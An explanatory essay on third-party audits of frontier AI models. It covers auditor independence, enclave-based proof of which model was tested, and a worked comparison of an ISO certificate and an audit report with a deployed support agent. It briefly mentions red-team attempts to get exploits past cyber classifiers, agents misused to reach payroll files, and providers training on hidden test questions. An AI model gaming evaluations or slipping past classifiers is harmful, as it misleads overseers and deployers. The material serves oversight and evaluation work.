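The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is the first standard for evaluators of frontier AI. Under it, payment may not depend on the result, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and they should be free to choose their own methods and measures. Brundage and colleagues would add several rules from financial auditing, including a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit and a waiting period for staff moving between auditor and developer.

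Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. That limit is hard to meet in such a small market. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the accord would get about 17% of its income from each if they all paid the same.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund for assessments. The six companies have instead each promised to hire an auditor by the end of 2026.

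Governments could also oversee the auditors. *The Frontier Act*, the U.S. House bill that would place outside evaluators inside leading developers, would require an "independent verification organization" to have a licence. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance on third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. These efforts may eventually make audits easier to compare, but for now a deployer has to look up each auditor's clients, fees and terms.

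The people who propose audits have interests too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, all of which could gain work or influence if developers adopted its proposals. This doesn't make the paper's argument wrong, and they also know the most about how such audits work.

### Proving that a test ran on a particular model

Even an honest auditor with only API access can't be sure that the model she tests is the one customers get. To rely on her score, a deployer needs evidence both that the test ran on a particular model and that the same model answers the deployer's requests.

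A secure enclave, the sealed part of a processor described earlier, could prove the first claim like this:

1. The provider loads its model into the enclave, and the auditor loads her hidden questions. Neither can read what the other has loaded.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the weights, one of the software and one of the questions.
3. The test runs inside the enclave.
4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the three hashes and the score.

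OpenMined has tried its PySyft software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips that have secure enclaves. Brundage and colleagues note that these trials used only small systems that weren't in production.

To prove the second claim, the provider would also have to sign its ordinary API answers with the same hash of the weights. Without such signatures, an auditor can compare statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and deployed models. Brundage and colleagues expect this comparison at AAL-2 and hardware proof only at AAL-4. A customer of Fable 5.2 currently has to take the auditor's or Anthropic's word that the deployed model is the one that was tested.

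Such a proof shows only how the test was run. If the questions are too easy or the token limit is too low, the score will be misleading, and the signature will make it look more official. An auditor also has to keep the provider from training on her questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest getting a promise from the provider and planting distinctive "canary" data in the test, which can later reveal whether a model was trained on it.

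The support firm can use a simple version of this for its own tests. Before testing, the tester computes a hash of the file that contains her tickets and pass mark, and emails the hash to the bank. If she later shows the bank the file, the bank can check that she didn't drop the difficult tickets or lower the pass mark afterwards. The bank still has to trust that she ran the test, and ran it only once.

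### Checking two documents line by line

Suppose the model provider gives the support firm two documents, both invented for this example. One is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering the development and supply of the provider's models. The other is an AAL-1 audit report. The auditors spent three weeks in August 2026 trying to get working exploits past Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, and all 200 attempts failed.

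It is now December. The tester compares both documents with the agent that the firm sells.

| What she checks | Certificate | Audit report | The firm's agent | Does the evidence carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Names none | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | No, unless the provider can show that the same classifiers protect both |
| Configuration | Not covered | Classifiers on, fallback off, a coding tool only | Classifiers on, fallback to Opus 4.8, 12 tools and administrator logins | Only in part |
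| Threat | Poor management of AI | A user who asks for a new exploit | A user who gets the agent to misuse ordinary commands | Mostly not |
| Date | March 2026, valid for three years | Tests in August 2026 | On sale in December 2026 | The certificate is current; the tests predate the model |
| Assumptions | The company keeps following its procedures | A person approves every command on another machine | The agent can take 30 steps without approval | No |

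The certificate passes the date check because it contains no claims about anything that changed. The audit report gives a deployer far more information but fails more checks.

Deployers also need to check how many of the attempts were independent. By the rule of three, 200 independent failed attacks are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5% for attacks of the same kind. If the auditors used 20 techniques with ten variations each, the attempts may not be independent, and the limit could be as high as 14%.

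Two of the mismatches are worth trying to fix. The tester can ask the provider whether the classifiers changed between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The firm can require a technician to approve every command on a customer's machine, which would make the auditors' assumption true. The firm can't fix the mismatch in the threat, because nobody in the audit tried to use a password the agent already had to get a payroll file.

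As things stand, the firm could write this to the bank:

> Our model supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how it manages AI and does not test the model. In August 2026, outside auditors made 200 attempts over three weeks to get a working exploit past the cyber filters of Fable 5.1, and none succeeded. We use the newer Fable 5.2, and our agent runs commands without a person approving each one, so this result may not hold for our product. The auditors did not examine our agent. We attach the results of our own tests of it, including the failures.

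Most salespeople would probably not like sending this, but the bank can act on it. For example, before signing, the bank could ask that each command require approval.

### How the claim grows along the supply chain

Now suppose that each company shortens the claim before passing it on.

| Who makes the claim | The claim | What the company left out or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | "In three weeks, none of our 200 attempts got a working exploit past the cyber filters of Fable 5.1." | Nothing |
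| Provider's sales team | "Independent auditors could not get past our cyber filters." | The effort, the version and the kind of attack |
| Support firm | "Our agent runs on a model that independent auditors found secure." | A result about filters became one about the model |
| Bank | "Independent auditors have checked our IT-support AI." | A result about the model became one about the product |
| Bank's business customer | "The bank's AI is certified secure." | An audit became a certificate, and one product became all of them |

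The sales team's sentence is careless but arguably true. The support firm's sentence is false because the auditors never found the model secure. The bank then repeats a claim it cannot check. By the last row, a test of whether a filter stops exploits has become a guarantee that covers passwords, payroll files and systems the auditors did not know about.

Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, and here four short edits are enough to cause that mistake. The support firm can stop the rewording by passing on the auditor's sentence unchanged, with a second sentence on how its product differs from what was audited. It can also require in its contracts that customers quote the result in full or not at all.

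### Whether certificates track tested safety

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of certified and uncertified AI products on the same safety tests. A researcher could run one by testing both groups with the same attacks. If 40% of the agents in one group leaked data and 20% in the other did, she would need about 172 products to have a good chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula for sizing a trial. The result couldn't show that certification made the agents safer, because careful companies may be more likely to apply, but a buyer only needs to know whether certified agents are safer, whatever the reason.

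The closest evidence concerns whether developers act on outside assessments. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 449 evaluation reports on leading models and classified 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), it found no public response in which the company named the finding and described a specific, proportionate fix. Of 211 findings that it could trace into policy, 40 had some documented influence, and only one led to binding action.

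The figure means that a deployer usually can't find out whether a published problem still exists. It doesn't show that developers ignored 86% of serious warnings, because they may have fixed some of the other problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator. The study covers published evaluations, not certificates or commissioned audits, which might have more influence because the developer has agreed to them.

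Critics of third-party assessment fear that it will produce paperwork and false comfort. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

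The criticism of paper compliance applies most strongly to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports when a seller offers them as evidence about dangerous capabilities. Both can be sound and still have almost no bearing on those capabilities. The criticism is weaker for AIUC-1, because someone tests the product by attacking it, and for an AAL-2 audit, because the auditors rerun tests themselves.

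When the audited company pays for the audit, the auditor's findings may be biased at every level, but, as with providers' own reports, favorable findings are distorted more than unfavorable ones. Insurers could partly counter this bias. Brundage and colleagues expect them to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and an insurer that trusted a lenient audit would have to pay for the resulting damage.

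Defenders of audits can also point out that the support firm has no better source on the underlying model than auditors with deeper access, even if the provider pays them. The firm can learn much more about that model from a detailed audit done with the safeguards removed than from spending its own $33,000 on testing, provided that it can see which version the auditors tested, how much effort they put in and what threat they considered.

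The critics are right, though, that audits can give false comfort, so the firm should treat good and bad results differently. It should take permissions away from the agent the same day an audit finds that the cyber filters fail, but it should not give the agent the payroll server password just because an audit finds nothing.
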